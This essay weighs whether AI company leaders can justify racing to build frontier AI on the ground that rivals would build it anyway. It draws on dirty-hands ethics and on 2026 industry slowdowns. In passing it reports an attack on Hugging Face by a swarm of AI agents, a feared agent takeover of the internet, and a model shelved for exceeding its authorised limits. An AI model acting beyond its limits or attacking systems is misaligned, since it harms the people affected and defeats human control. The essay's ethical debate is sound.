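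Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic makes its rivals safer through a race to the top. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they compete with it for staff who care about safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits do this. But he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also draws other companies into a race to superintelligence, and that the "top" is still woefully inadequate. The effects on safety and speed are both hard to measure, partly because they can have the same cause. For example, a rival may learn from a successful launch that customers want safe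 models and that catching up would be very profitable.

Entry can lower total risk and still be disproportionate. Suppose it removes 7 points of risk that rivals would have created and adds 5 of the firm's own, so the total falls by 2. If creating a risk is worse than leaving one in place, the firm's 5 points should count for more. If it is 1.4 times as bad, the two sides balance (5 × 1.4 = 7). Anyone who thinks the ratio is higher should tell the firm to stay out.

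The leader of a cautious firm also has more than two options. Amodei mentions in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Suppose the firm stays well behind its rivals, so that it influences them less but also builds less dangerous systems. If the rivals' risk then falls to 7% and the firm's own risk is 2%, the total is 9%, which is lower than the total if the firm tries to lead.

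Another option is to build nothing and campaign for a slowdown. Suppose a slowdown would cut the risk to 4%, and a failed campaign would leave it at 12%. With a chance p of success, the expected risk is

4p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 8p

which is below the 10% that entry offers whenever p is above 25%.

| Option | Risk from rivals | Firm's own risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out and do nothing | 12% | 0% | 12% |
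| Enter and try to lead | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Enter but stay well behind | 7% | 2% | 9% |
| Campaign from outside, with a 30% chance of success | 9.6% | 0% | 9.6% |

The 25% figure is too high for anyone who thinks creating a risk is worse than leaving one in place, because the campaigner creates no risk. If creating a risk is even 1.2 times as bad as leaving one in place, a campaign needs a 12.5% chance of success to be the better choice.

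A company can both build and campaign, and people may listen to its head more than to an outsider. If the firm enters and also has a 10% chance of causing the slowdown, its total falls from 10% to 9.4%, and an outside campaign needs a 32.5% chance of success to do better. The events of September 2026 partly support both strategies. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call to slow down soon after he published it, which an outsider could hardly have achieved. But he also thinks the call was well received because others had prepared people for it, among them Coxon, who had drawn attention to the danger by leaving.

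No one knows how likely a slowdown is. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected the idea with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto concluded that a slowdown wasn't going to happen. By the end of November, though, the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington. A reasonable person could put the chance of a real slowdown at 10% or at 40%, and the two estimates would justify opposite choices.

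### "Someone else will do it"

A friend makes the same argument to Williams's chemist George, urging him to take a weapons job before a more zealous man does. Williams used the story in 1973 to criticise utilitarianism, which implies that George should obviously accept, since the research will go ahead anyway and will go more slowly in his hands. Williams thought people bear a special responsibility for their own actions, and he objected that utilitarianism makes George just as responsible for what the other man would do. He also thought George need not drop the convictions he has built his life around whenever someone else's plans would make it useful.

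Williams accepted that consequences can decide such cases. In a companion story, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, though he denied that this was obvious. An AI leader's stakes are far closer to Jim's than to George's, and someone who could be certain of lowering every living person's risk by 2 points would need a better reason to refuse than wanting to stay out of a dirty business.

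But AI leaders usually can't make the argument that George's friend makes. The weapons laboratory has one vacancy, so if George takes it, the zealous man cannot. When a cautious firm enters the AI race, its rivals keep their laboratories, as if the weapons laboratory had hired both men and set them to compete. "Someone else will do it" justifies building only if the cautious firm takes the place of someone worse. If the others will carry on anyway, that is, if anything, a reason to doubt that one more competitor will help.

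Victor Tadros has defended a choice closer to the AI leader's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a person may join a war she knows is unjust to make sure her side fights with more restraint. The encyclopedia questions whether a single recruit could achieve enough to make up for the wrongs she would have to commit or condone, since armies are authoritarian and she would be under constant pressure to kill people she has no right to harm. A conscript is in a better position, since she did not choose to be there and can at least limit the damage, perhaps while looking for a chance to desert.

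The doubt about the recruit applies fairly well to a junior engineer at a reckless company. A chief executive has far more control, and can forbid things that a private soldier can only refuse to do. Even so, an executive who enters the race resembles a general who brings another army into an unjust war. His own troops may behave well, but the enemy will recruit more soldiers to meet them, which prolongs the war. He has to weigh that harm against the good of his troops' restraint.

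The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Cécile Fabre's idea of a "second best" justification. Suppose a country planning an unjust war spies on its intended victim, learns that a suspected military site is really civilian, and so leaves it alone. Fabre thinks the country may have been justified in spying, and perhaps had a duty to, although the spying remains tainted and the country should not have been planning the war.

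Her distinction helps with Amodei's argument in Part 2 that the question was never just whether to build AI but also how. He is right that careful developers create less danger than careless ones. A company that builds AI has a duty to test its models and guard them from thieves. But it could fulfil this duty completely and still be wrong to build.

### An emergency of the leader's own making

Suppose a camper ignores the warning signs and lights a fire in a dry forest, and the wind carries it towards a village. The only way to stop it is to burn a farmer's field as a firebreak. The camper should burn the field, because being to blame for the fire is no reason to let the village burn. But the emergency does not excuse lighting the first fire. Similarly, in American criminal law, the Model Penal Code allows a defence of necessity but limits it for people who recklessly or negligently created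 the situation they had to escape.

An AI leader may be in the camper's position. Imagine that before the cautious firm existed, the risk from other companies was 6%. The firm's early models impressed investors and alarmed its competitors, which set off a race. Now the risk from rivals will be 12% if the firm withdraws, while the total risk will be 10% if it continues. Its leader can truthfully say that continuing is safer than stopping. But the venture as a whole has raised the risk from 6% to 10%, even if the leader made the right choice at every later step.

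Whether building the technology is the lesser evil can depend on which alternative a leader compares it with. Amodei says Anthropic aims to reduce the overall risk compared to what it would be if the company did not exist. That is the right standard, and it is demanding because he must count against Anthropic any speeding up of its competitors that it has caused. A leader who compares continuing only with stopping tomorrow sets an easier standard, under which the damage already done becomes a reason to carry on.

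Whether necessity excuses the earlier contribution depends on what the leader could have foreseen. Someone who joined when several companies were already racing contributed less to the race than the people who started it. But a leader who founded a company because competition was making AI dangerous could have foreseen that another competitor would add to the danger. In either case, necessity excuses at most the decision to continue. A leader who helped create the race has a stronger duty than a bystander to end it, just as the camper who caused the fire has more reason than other visitors to stay and fight it.

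### Imaginary emergencies and interested judges

Henry Shue, who came to regard the ticking bomb as a fantasy, explained that such stories mislead by adding convenient details, such as certainty that the prisoner knows where the bomb is, and leaving out awkward ones. A state that wants to torture only in a real emergency needs people who already know how, so it must maintain an institution that trains and keeps torturers even when there is no bomb.

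The argument from rivals has a similar gap. In it, the careful company is ahead and uses its lead to make the technology safe. To get ahead, the company must first race for years, raise enormous sums and promise investors a return. By then, it may no longer be a company that would use its lead that way. The invented case leaves all of this out, including the company's shareholders and its next model.

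It also leaves out that the person judging the emergency stands to gain from one answer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's warning that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei headed the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public. The share sale raised $81.3 billion in November, the largest amount in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

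Having a stake in the answer does not make a leader wrong, but it makes small errors in the leader's own favor more likely, and the cautious firm's margin for error is only 2 percentage points. Few people who could become billionaires by estimating a risk at 5% would trust themselves to notice that it was really 8%.

Honest people can make the same mistake without greed. If a hundred thoughtful people each estimate how much founding an AI company would reduce the danger, and in fact it would make no difference, some will guess too high and others too low. The people who found companies will be those with the most favourable estimates, and they will sincerely believe their own figures. A leader should therefore count most other cautious people's decisions not to build as evidence against building, and should want a wider margin in its favour than the calculation alone requires.

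### Carlsmith's reasons and Saunders's rules

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written for years about how AI might escape human control, joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic might be the cause, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also denies that the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. In his view, the only serious justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway.

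He still believes the world is probably better off with Anthropic in it, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A leading company can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation with unusual credibility. He judges that these benefits outweigh what Anthropic adds to the race. He says his own choice does not depend on this judgement, because one person may do good work inside an institution that does harm overall. That seems right for someone who works on a model's character, but a chief executive cannot use the same argument, because the executive is responsible for whether the company as a whole does more harm than good.

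Carlsmith also considers the objection that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing but all would do better if none did. If so, perhaps a responsible company should act as it wants every company to act, and stop. He replies that some competitors plan to keep racing whatever anyone else does, so they would not follow its example. This is a good reason not to stop unconditionally, but it doesn't count against offering to stop if the others will, since a company loses little if they refuse.

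Saunders distrusts choosing the action with the best expected results, because it gives no protection against a mistaken picture of the world or a corrupted motive. He observes that plausible calculations supported both joining the Manhattan Project and dropping the bomb on Japan. He prefers rules that would be good for anyone in a similar position to follow, including people who are wrong about that position.

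One of Saunders's rules is never to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He ranks the possible evidence. Mathematical proof would be best, but he thinks it is impossible for AI. Finding that a system can behave dangerously and then patching that particular behaviour ranks far lower. He considers this unacceptable where a catastrophe is possible, because developers who don't understand the problem cannot know how many others like it remain. A general feeling that the system is probably fine ranks last.

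He also wants the benefits to exceed the costs by a wide margin. A ratio of 1.1 is not enough for him, but a ratio of 10 might be, if the people making the estimates are confident that they haven't made a tenfold error. The cautious firm's ratio is 1.4. To reach 10 with the same benefit, it would have to cut its own risk to 0.7 of a point.

Saunders gives little attention to a drawback of his rule. He says he fears the harms of action more than those of inaction because some failures allow no recovery, but nobody would recover if the rivals destroyed the world either. In the invented case, where the figures are certain, his margin would leave everyone facing a 12% risk when they could have faced 10%. The margin is easier to defend as a correction for bias. Leaders who guess at the figures have many reasons to guess in favour of building, so a rule that looks too strict for a perfect judge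 may be about right for them.

Saunders saw how hard it is to keep to such a limit when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for dangerous models. The first draft did not say whether the company would release a system at the "Critical" level, where the dangers included millions of deaths. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether Saunders couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to release one. Several employees argued for a firm commitment and OpenAI adopted it, though the chief executive kept the power to overrule the safety advisers. The executive's question resembles the ticking-bomb argument, because almost anyone can imagine a case in which releasing the system would be right. A company that plans around such a case will more easily believe that it faces one.

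Carlsmith and Saunders agree more than their conclusions suggest. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may one day have to leave the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Saunders wants the company to write down in advance what would make it stop, such as a comfortable lead or a change in its rivals, and to plan how it would do so. A company could stop without shutting down, by working on making its existing models more reliable instead of building more capable ones. Carlsmith's weighing may be good enough for someone deciding whether to take a job, but Saunders's written conditions are better for the leader of a company, who has more power to do harm and more to gain from a favourable answer.

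### What a plea of necessity commits a leader to

C. A. J. Coady, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dirty hands, also criticizes how philosophers treat emergencies. They often describe a leader who has two terrible options and no control over the circumstances, then write as though the circumstances could never change. Real leaders have time before and after the crisis, and Coady thinks that anyone who pleads necessity takes on a duty to change whatever made the act necessary.

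He calls it extrication when a politician prolongs an inherited unjust war only to end it decently. The politician should then use the peace to prevent another such war, for instance by changing the colonial policies that fed it, removing belligerent officials from the defence ministry and reconsidering the alliances that drew the country in. This may take courage, imagination and luck.

Walzer suspected that terrorists who called violence their last resort had never worked through the other possibilities, and that the resort to terror was "just last for the sake of the excuse". Coady notes that Walzer did not show the same suspicion towards governments. Companies merit it too. When an AI leader says there is no alternative to racing, one can ask which alternatives the company has tried, in what order, and what happened.

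For an AI leader, extrication would mean working for laws that bind the leader's own company, offering to slow down if competitors do, and accepting some commercial loss to make the offer believable. It would also mean not obstructing other people's attempts to end the race. The leader does not have to succeed, or to withdraw at once. But a company that spends a hundred times as much on winning the race as on ending it would struggle to persuade anyone that it was racing only because it had to.

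### The slowdowns of 2026

By this standard, Anthropic's record before the autumn of 2026 was mixed. Saunders criticised the company for its part in the debate over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Anthropic successfully pressed to remove a planned Frontier Model Division, which would have advised the state's attorney general and could have built expertise in government. It later accepted the amended bill as workable. In June 2026 Amodei went much further. Using aviation as a comparison, he called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for a government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. He also promised substantial money to support the proposal.

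In between, Anthropic weakened one of its own restraints. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change follows from the argument from rivals. But Amodei based his case for building on the claim that many others could build the technology too, which suggests that a significant lead would be hard to get. If every company set the same condition, none would have to pause while the race stayed close.

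Amodei changed his position in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he explained that calls for a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Newer models, he wrote, were a "gold mine" of insight. He also cited that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

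If more time would greatly reduce the risk, racing at full speed is not the least harmful option whenever a slower pace is available. Amodei proposed three steps to slow down: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and attempted coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators are the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone. Amodei also insisted that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

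Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face attack. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. These sacrifices are hard to reconcile with the claim that no company can risk stopping. They count for less as extrication, because OpenAI was dealing with dangers in its own systems, as any responsible manufacturer would, and such a pause does not by itself make the next race less likely.

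On 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No incident had forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others were to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

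The company also began to test a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model for research that would make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter of what he thinks every company should have to observe. There is a respectable reason for the gap, because a company that waits loses ground unless its rivals wait too. He also asked that regulators be able to stop the training of models that fall short of safety standards, and that federal law leave states free to be stricter.

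Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. They proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and companies could raise that limit in stages as their safety methods improved. They said OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control to get it. But as UA.News points out, they did not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without enforcement, a shared promise to be careful leaves each company with the same reason to race as before.

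There are also reasons to doubt how well the companies keep their promises. thezvi thinks that evaluators have received less access than Anthropic and OpenAI pledged, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. An Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state rules. Critics suspect the company of writing rules to suit itself. That would be a poor form of extrication, though rules that suit a company can also make everyone safer.

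These efforts are more than a gesture, since Anthropic gave up time in a close race and its chief executive asked for laws that would let officials stop his own company. Coady's test does not require success, and a leader who does these things has a much better plea of necessity than one who only complains about competitors. The difficulty is that Amodei still considers stopping altogether "infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe AI could not be built safely.

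Only the fear of authoritarian states appeals to necessity, since the other two reasons do not depend on rivals. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would welcome an indefinite pause by everyone, and complains that he has not explained why he thinks AI can be built safely or how he would discover that it can't. Amodei's answer about a pause would help show whether he can claim to be choosing the lesser of two evils, because a leader who would carry on even if rivals stopped is risking other people's lives for benefits that seem worth it, and cannot blame rivals for that choice.

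## Who may choose a lesser evil for everyone else

A leader who picks the lesser evil still has to explain why the choice was theirs to make. An elected politician can at least point to the election, but the head of an AI company has no such mandate, even though their choice affects far more people than most politicians' choices do.

In his 1973 article, Walzer asked why people single out politicians when "the other entrepreneurs in an open society" also lie and intrigue. He answered that politicians claim to act for us while also serving themselves, that they rule over us, and that they use violence, sometimes against us. An AI executive is one of these other entrepreneurs, but has more in common with Walzer's politician than a shoe factory owner does.

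### What an executive shares with a politician

Walzer thought that most entrepreneurs merely cater to our interests, whereas a politician acts on our behalf and "even in our name". Someone who waters her neighbour's tomatoes acts for his benefit, but she can sell his flat in his name only if he has authorised her to. AI leaders say they act for everyone's benefit, as Anthropic's founders did in their letter to investors, but humanity never authorised them to act in its name.

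AI leaders have the same mixed motives as politicians. Walzer suspected that politicians who hustle for the public also hustle for power and glory. He added that even those who would like to behave better probably can't, because competitors who are ready to lie "set the terms of the competition". This closely resembles the argument from rivals, but Walzer used it to explain why people distrust politicians. It gives people the same reason to distrust AI leaders.

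The comparison is less exact for ruling, because politicians tax people, license them and forbid them to do things, and an AI company does none of this to the public. But Walzer also wrote that politicians take chances for our greater good that put us in danger, and an AI leader fits that description better than many politicians do. A shoe manufacturer's customers can buy their shoes elsewhere, but nobody can escape the cautious firm's 5 points of risk by switching to another company.

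An AI leader who would also die in the catastrophe does not make the gamble fair by sharing the risk, just as a mountaineer could not fairly rope a sleeping stranger to himself and start climbing. Walzer noted that the politician sometimes puts himself in danger too, "but politics, after all, is his adventure. It is not ..." Musk spoke of AI as this kind of adventure when he said he would at least like to be alive to see how it turned out.

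Politicians and AI leaders differ most in their use of violence. A company has no army or prisons, and the cautious firm's leader does not use force against anyone. This difference matters less than it might seem, because Walzer thought that Max Weber had perhaps overemphasised the role of violence in politics, and that people usually picture a bad politician as a liar, not a killer. An AI leader therefore has a politician's temptations and power to endanger people, without having been elected. On Walzer's reasoning, the public should be at least as wary of AI leaders as of politicians.

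### Dirty hands outside politics

Walzer wrote that people can no doubt get their hands dirty in private life, and that sometimes they should. If dirty hands were limited to politicians, an AI leader who chose the lesser evil would simply have done right.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Stocker goes further and rejects limiting dirty hands to politics, because they have the same structure as many other moral conflicts. In such conflicts, a duty can still carry weight when the person cannot fulfil it, and an act can deserve criticism even though the person should not have acted differently. Both points apply to the sister who let her brother down to help an injured cyclist.

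Whether an executive can have dirty hands also depends on what causes them. De Wijze's *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution* explains that some philosophers trace them to a clash between a politician's public duties and private morality, which would exclude anyone without public office. Others trace them to a clash between moral principles and good results, or to a conflict between values, such as liberty and equality, that cannot be ranked. These last two kinds of conflict can arise anywhere. De Wijze takes no side, but his list of conditions does not require the person to hold office. The cautious firm's leader faces a clash between principle and results, since endangering people is wrong but in this case lowers the total danger.

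Muel Kaptein and Johan Wempe, who write about business ethics, have applied the idea of dirty hands to companies, arguing that managers sometimes face an unavoidable conflict between the interests of the people a business affects and the survival of the business. For example, a company may have to decide whether to dismiss staff to increase its returns, or spend more on protecting the environment than the law requires. These cases are much milder than an AI leader's. Employees have contracts and can look for other work, and most companies could close without making the world more dangerous. An AI leader who appeals to the company's survival must show that its survival is good for the people at risk, because they have no other reason to care about it.

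Some philosophers would defend a politician's dirty hands by citing the special duties of the role. Walzer wrote that political leaders are there to protect the community. An executive might similarly claim a duty to keep the company competitive for its shareholders. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the duties of a role depend on ordinary morality, which can also override them. In the American case of Tarasoff, a client told a university counsellor that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. The counsellor broke confidentiality by telling the police but did not warn the woman, and the client killed her. A court later held that the counsellor should have warned her or her family. The danger to one person was enough to override the counsellor's duty of confidentiality, so an executive's duty to make money for shareholders also gives way when billions of lives are in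 danger.

An executive would also struggle to justify a claim to special powers in an emergency. Walzer thought that individuals defending their own lives may attack only their attackers, but that political communities in extreme danger "seem to have different and larger prerogatives". He admitted that he could not fully explain the difference. An AI company is not a political community, so on Walzer's view it lacks these prerogatives. If private groups had them too, so would every competitor that sincerely believes it is saving the world, which the leader of a cautious firm would hardly welcome.

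### The AI ethicist's dilemma

The phrase "dirty hands" already has another use in discussions of AI. In *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem* (Communications of the ACM), Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher consider an ethicist who discovers that a technology company's products do harm. She can join the company or take its money and use its power to change things, or she can stay outside and keep her independence, though perhaps nobody will listen.

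They see advantages in working from within, since an insider can talk directly to decision-makers. But a company may employ an ethicist to show that it takes ethics seriously and then carry on as before. They cite Timnit Gebru, who tried to change Google from the inside, seemingly lost her job after co-writing an article on the dangers of large language models, and later founded an independent research institute. They recommend combining inside and outside work, but put more hope in outside pressure and government regulation.

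The ethicist's dilemma is about complicity. If she joins, she lends her reputation to harm that other people do, and she may strengthen what she hoped to reform. An AI leader decides whether the company takes the harmful action at all. If the ethicist resigns, the product stays on the market, but the leader can withdraw it. Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic was much closer to the ethicist's choice than to his chief executive's.

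Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher suggest that the ethicist imagine challenging the company openly and ask whether it would resist, ignore or punish her. An AI leader cannot use this exercise to test their own independence, because the leader largely determines how the company would respond. But the leader can make sure that an employee who challenges the company has no reason to fear its response.

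### Deciding without authority

An engineer who lives in a block of flats thinks the old boiler in the basement is dangerous. Without telling anyone, she replaces it with one she designed, which is slightly less likely to explode. Her neighbours are safer, and they might thank her if they understood boilers. They could still object that she should not have decided alone what risk they would all live with.

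Their complaint would stand even if the engineer had calculated the risk correctly. It would be weaker if the old boiler had been about to explode at three in the morning, because she would have had no time to call a meeting. But once the neighbours were awake, she ought to ask them what to do next. AI leaders have known about the danger for years, so they cannot claim they had no time to ask.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson made a similar point about democratic officials. In a passage quoted by de Wijze, he argued that officials who do wrong for the public good without citizens' consent "commit a further wrong" by violating the democratic process. They also make it doubtful whether the decision was justified at all, by weakening the public discussion in which people could judge it. The second point applies almost unchanged to an AI leader. If outsiders had no part in the decision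 to build, they had no chance to ask how the firm arrived at 5 points rather than 8.

His first point needs some adjustment, because an executive holds no public office and so cannot have broken its terms. People in business also make decisions that hurt others without asking permission. A baker who opens a better shop may ruin the baker across the street without wronging anyone. Whether an executive commits the additional wrong depends on the kind of decision. Few people would let a company open a nuclear power station merely because its own engineers thought the reactor safe enough. They would expect a public authority to license it, since those who would suffer from a mistake could neither avoid nor undo it. Building AI that could kill everyone is the same kind of decision.

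AI companies do not have permission to impose risks on everyone else just because the law lets them build. If the law does not forbid something, it only follows that the state will not stop it. Legislators who have never considered a risk have not authorised a company to impose it, just as the engineer's neighbours did not authorise the installation of a boiler by having no rule against it.

Some critics of Walzer think that democracies can do without dirty hands. David Shugarman compares democratic dirty hands to a "free slave", because a politician who rigs an election to save democracy destroys what he means to save. On this view, officials may use deceit or force only if democratic institutions have approved it in advance. The police may deceive a suspect, for instance, because the law allows and limits this. De Wijze disagrees that this removes the problem, and he is probably right,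 since no law can anticipate every emergency. But the police example shows how an AI leader could reduce the additional wrong. A legislature could decide whether companies may build the most powerful systems, how much risk they may create and who can stop them. Amodei's proposal that governments should be able to block dangerous models would give the public part of this power. Until such laws exist, his company will keep making the decision itself.

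### Whether citizens share the dirt

If voters authorise a politician to do something terrible on their behalf, they may share the guilt. Martin Hollis argued that political authority in a democracy comes from the people, so when politicians' hands get dirty, "so do ours". Thompson similarly held that a politician with dirty hands acts with our consent and on our principles.

David Archard reached the same conclusion through the division of labour. A community gives some of its members the job of governing. Archard thinks it divides up moral permissions and duties too, so politicians may do things that other people may not. The citizens who gave them the job therefore share the taint. De Wijze accepts that citizens, including those who opposed the decision, are complicit, though usually less so than their leaders.

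Coady objects that giving someone a job does not authorise everything they might do to get it done. A shopkeeper who hires a debt collector has not agreed to torture, even if torture is the only way to recover the money. Coady also argues that politicians with dirty hands often break the law or the promises that got them elected, which makes it even harder to claim that voters consented.

Coady also doubts that there is a single "we" who consents. Suppose a government tortures a child to make her father reveal where a bomb is. Citizens who think this was wrong but had to be done share the guilt. Others think the government should never have done it, and a few may think it was not wrong at all in the circumstances. Coady argues that neither group has dirty hands merely because they are citizens. Opponents may still feel ashamed of their country and have a special responsibility to criticise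 what it did. In *The Institutional Laundry*, Kirby (2023) defends the public more broadly, arguing that democratic authorisation can leave officials with dirty hands while citizens keep theirs clean.

Coady's position seems the most plausible. A citizen's share of the guilt should depend on what she supported or could have prevented, not on where she was born. A voter who backs a candidate because he promises to let AI companies race is more involved than one who votes against him or votes for him because of his hospital policy.

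### Deciding for people in every country

All these arguments assume that the leader and the citizens belong to the same democracy. An AI leader's decisions affect people in every country, including those who live under dictatorships and have no vote. A nurse in Nairobi cannot vote against the cautious firm's leader or the American senators who might regulate the firm. By Hollis's reasoning, she has no share in the guilt because she lent nobody her authority, but the leader also has no authority over her.

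If Congress passed a law allowing the firm to build, that would be much better than the leader deciding alone, because elected representatives would have debated the risk and could later change their minds. But about 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and they would still face a danger that another country's government had approved. They could reasonably ask for an international agreement, or at least for a say through their own governments.

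Walzer's own example has the same gap, since the politician's voters live at home and the prisoner he tortures is a rebel in a colony. Even if every voter had approved of the torture, the prisoner would still have had a right not to suffer it. Authorisation can make the voters share the guilt, but it does not lessen the wrong to him. It can weaken the complaints of the people who give it, because someone who has had a fair say in a decision has less reason to object that others made it for her.

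Shareholders authorise an AI company in a narrower sense, because they provide its money and can usually vote for its directors. On Coady's reasoning, an investor who read the warnings in Anthropic's share filing and bought shares because she hoped the company would win the race is more involved in the choice than most of the public. But she can authorise the firm to risk only her own money, because she has no right to risk other people's lives. Customers have authorised even less, since a student who pays for help with her French homework has not agreed to let the company risk human survival.

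An AI leader has fewer people to share the guilt with than a politician does. A politician who has done something terrible can tell the voters, with some truth, that he acted on their behalf. An AI leader can say this to the company's directors and investors, and perhaps to officials who encouraged the AI race, but to almost no one else whom the company endangers.

### Whether people want leaders to do this

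Walzer wrote that we want the candidate with scruples to make his corrupt deal. Coady replies that only some of us do. The political theorist Edward Hall also argues that the theory of dirty hands conflicts with attitudes that responsible citizens have towards powerful politicians. Walzer himself recognised at least one such attitude, since he thought it reasonable to fear people who seek the power to put others in danger.

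*Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders during a Global Health Crisis* (Everett, Colombatto et al., 2021) reports an experiment on how people react to leaders who accept a sacrifice for the greater good. It was run in 22 countries in November and December 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read what a leader thought about one of five real controversies. Three were about whether to sacrifice some people's interests or rights for the good of others, for example by giving scarce ventilators to the young before the old. The other two were about whether a country should send medicine or protective equipment wherever in the world it would do the most good, or keep it for its own citizens.

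The researchers then asked participants how much they trusted the leader, on a scale from 1 to 7. In a separate task, participants voted on which of two leaders should control a real donation to UNICEF, knowing the winner could keep some of the money. The analysis included 17,591 people for the ratings and 12,638 for the vote, and adjusted for whether participants agreed with the policy.

| Dilemma | Trust in a leader who put the greatest overall good first | Trust in a leader who disagreed | Chance of a vote for the first leader |
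|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrificing some people for others | 3.35 | 4.95 | 21% |
| Helping all countries or one's own | 4.51 | 3.98 | 50% |

People clearly trusted leaders less when they favoured sacrificing some people for others. The ratings are stronger evidence than the votes. The researchers excluded nearly half the participants for failing a test of whether they had understood the voting task. A second planned analysis of the votes, using a simpler statistical model, put the two chances at 30% and 49%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

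These results count against the idea that people simply want leaders who will do harm for a good cause. They do not refute Walzer, because the leaders in the experiment argued confidently and expressed no guilt. One said that "sometimes you have to sacrifice the right to privacy for the greater good". Walzer's politician would have admitted that the sacrifice was wrong, and participants might have trusted him more for it. People can also want a leader to do something and still trust him less afterward. Walzer expected this, since he thought we are suspicious even of the best politicians who win.

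AI leaders should be careful about applying these results to their own decisions. The cautious firm does not sacrifice the old for the young, because everyone's risk falls by the same amount. The controversies over medicine may be more relevant, since participants trusted leaders who counted everyone equally more than leaders who put their own country first. If people feel the same way about AI, a leader who says the company must race so that America stays ahead may lose trust abroad and perhaps at home.

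Pollsters could ask about the race directly, but the results would depend heavily on the wording. Someone who opposes building superintelligence may still prefer a careful company to a reckless one if she believes that somebody will build it anyway. Pollsters would have to ask whether she opposes building it, which company she prefers, and whether she believes it will be built regardless. Even a large majority in favour of the careful company would not authorise it to build superintelligence. Voters can set terms for a politician and remove him if he breaks them, whereas poll respondents have no further control over how a company uses their answers.

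### Who is exposed and who is responsible

AI experts see a wide gap between the people who face AI's dangers and the people who ought to deal with them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study of 272 experts from late 2025. Over three rounds covering 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to AI-enabled weapons, the experts gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and revised their answers.

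The experts rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They rated responsibility on a similar scale, where responsibility combined a group's duty to address the risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm. The figures below are the typical median ratings across most of the 24 risks.

| Group | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
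| Members of the public and others affected by AI | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3–4 | 4–5 |

Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 to 5 for responsibility. One expert thought they bore more responsibility than private companies because they are ultimately the ones who must protect the public. The experts thought developers were vulnerable mainly to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation. Executives would die along with everyone else in an extinction, but in most lesser disasters they would probably be safer than the people their products harmed.

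The experts also rated the race among the five most severe risks. On average they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, and about 7% if they took practical, affordable precautions. "Catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far less than extinction. The experts chose to take part in the study, and their judgements do not measure public opinion. The findings are still a problem for the argument from rivals, because the experts treated the race as a danger that developers have a duty to reduce.

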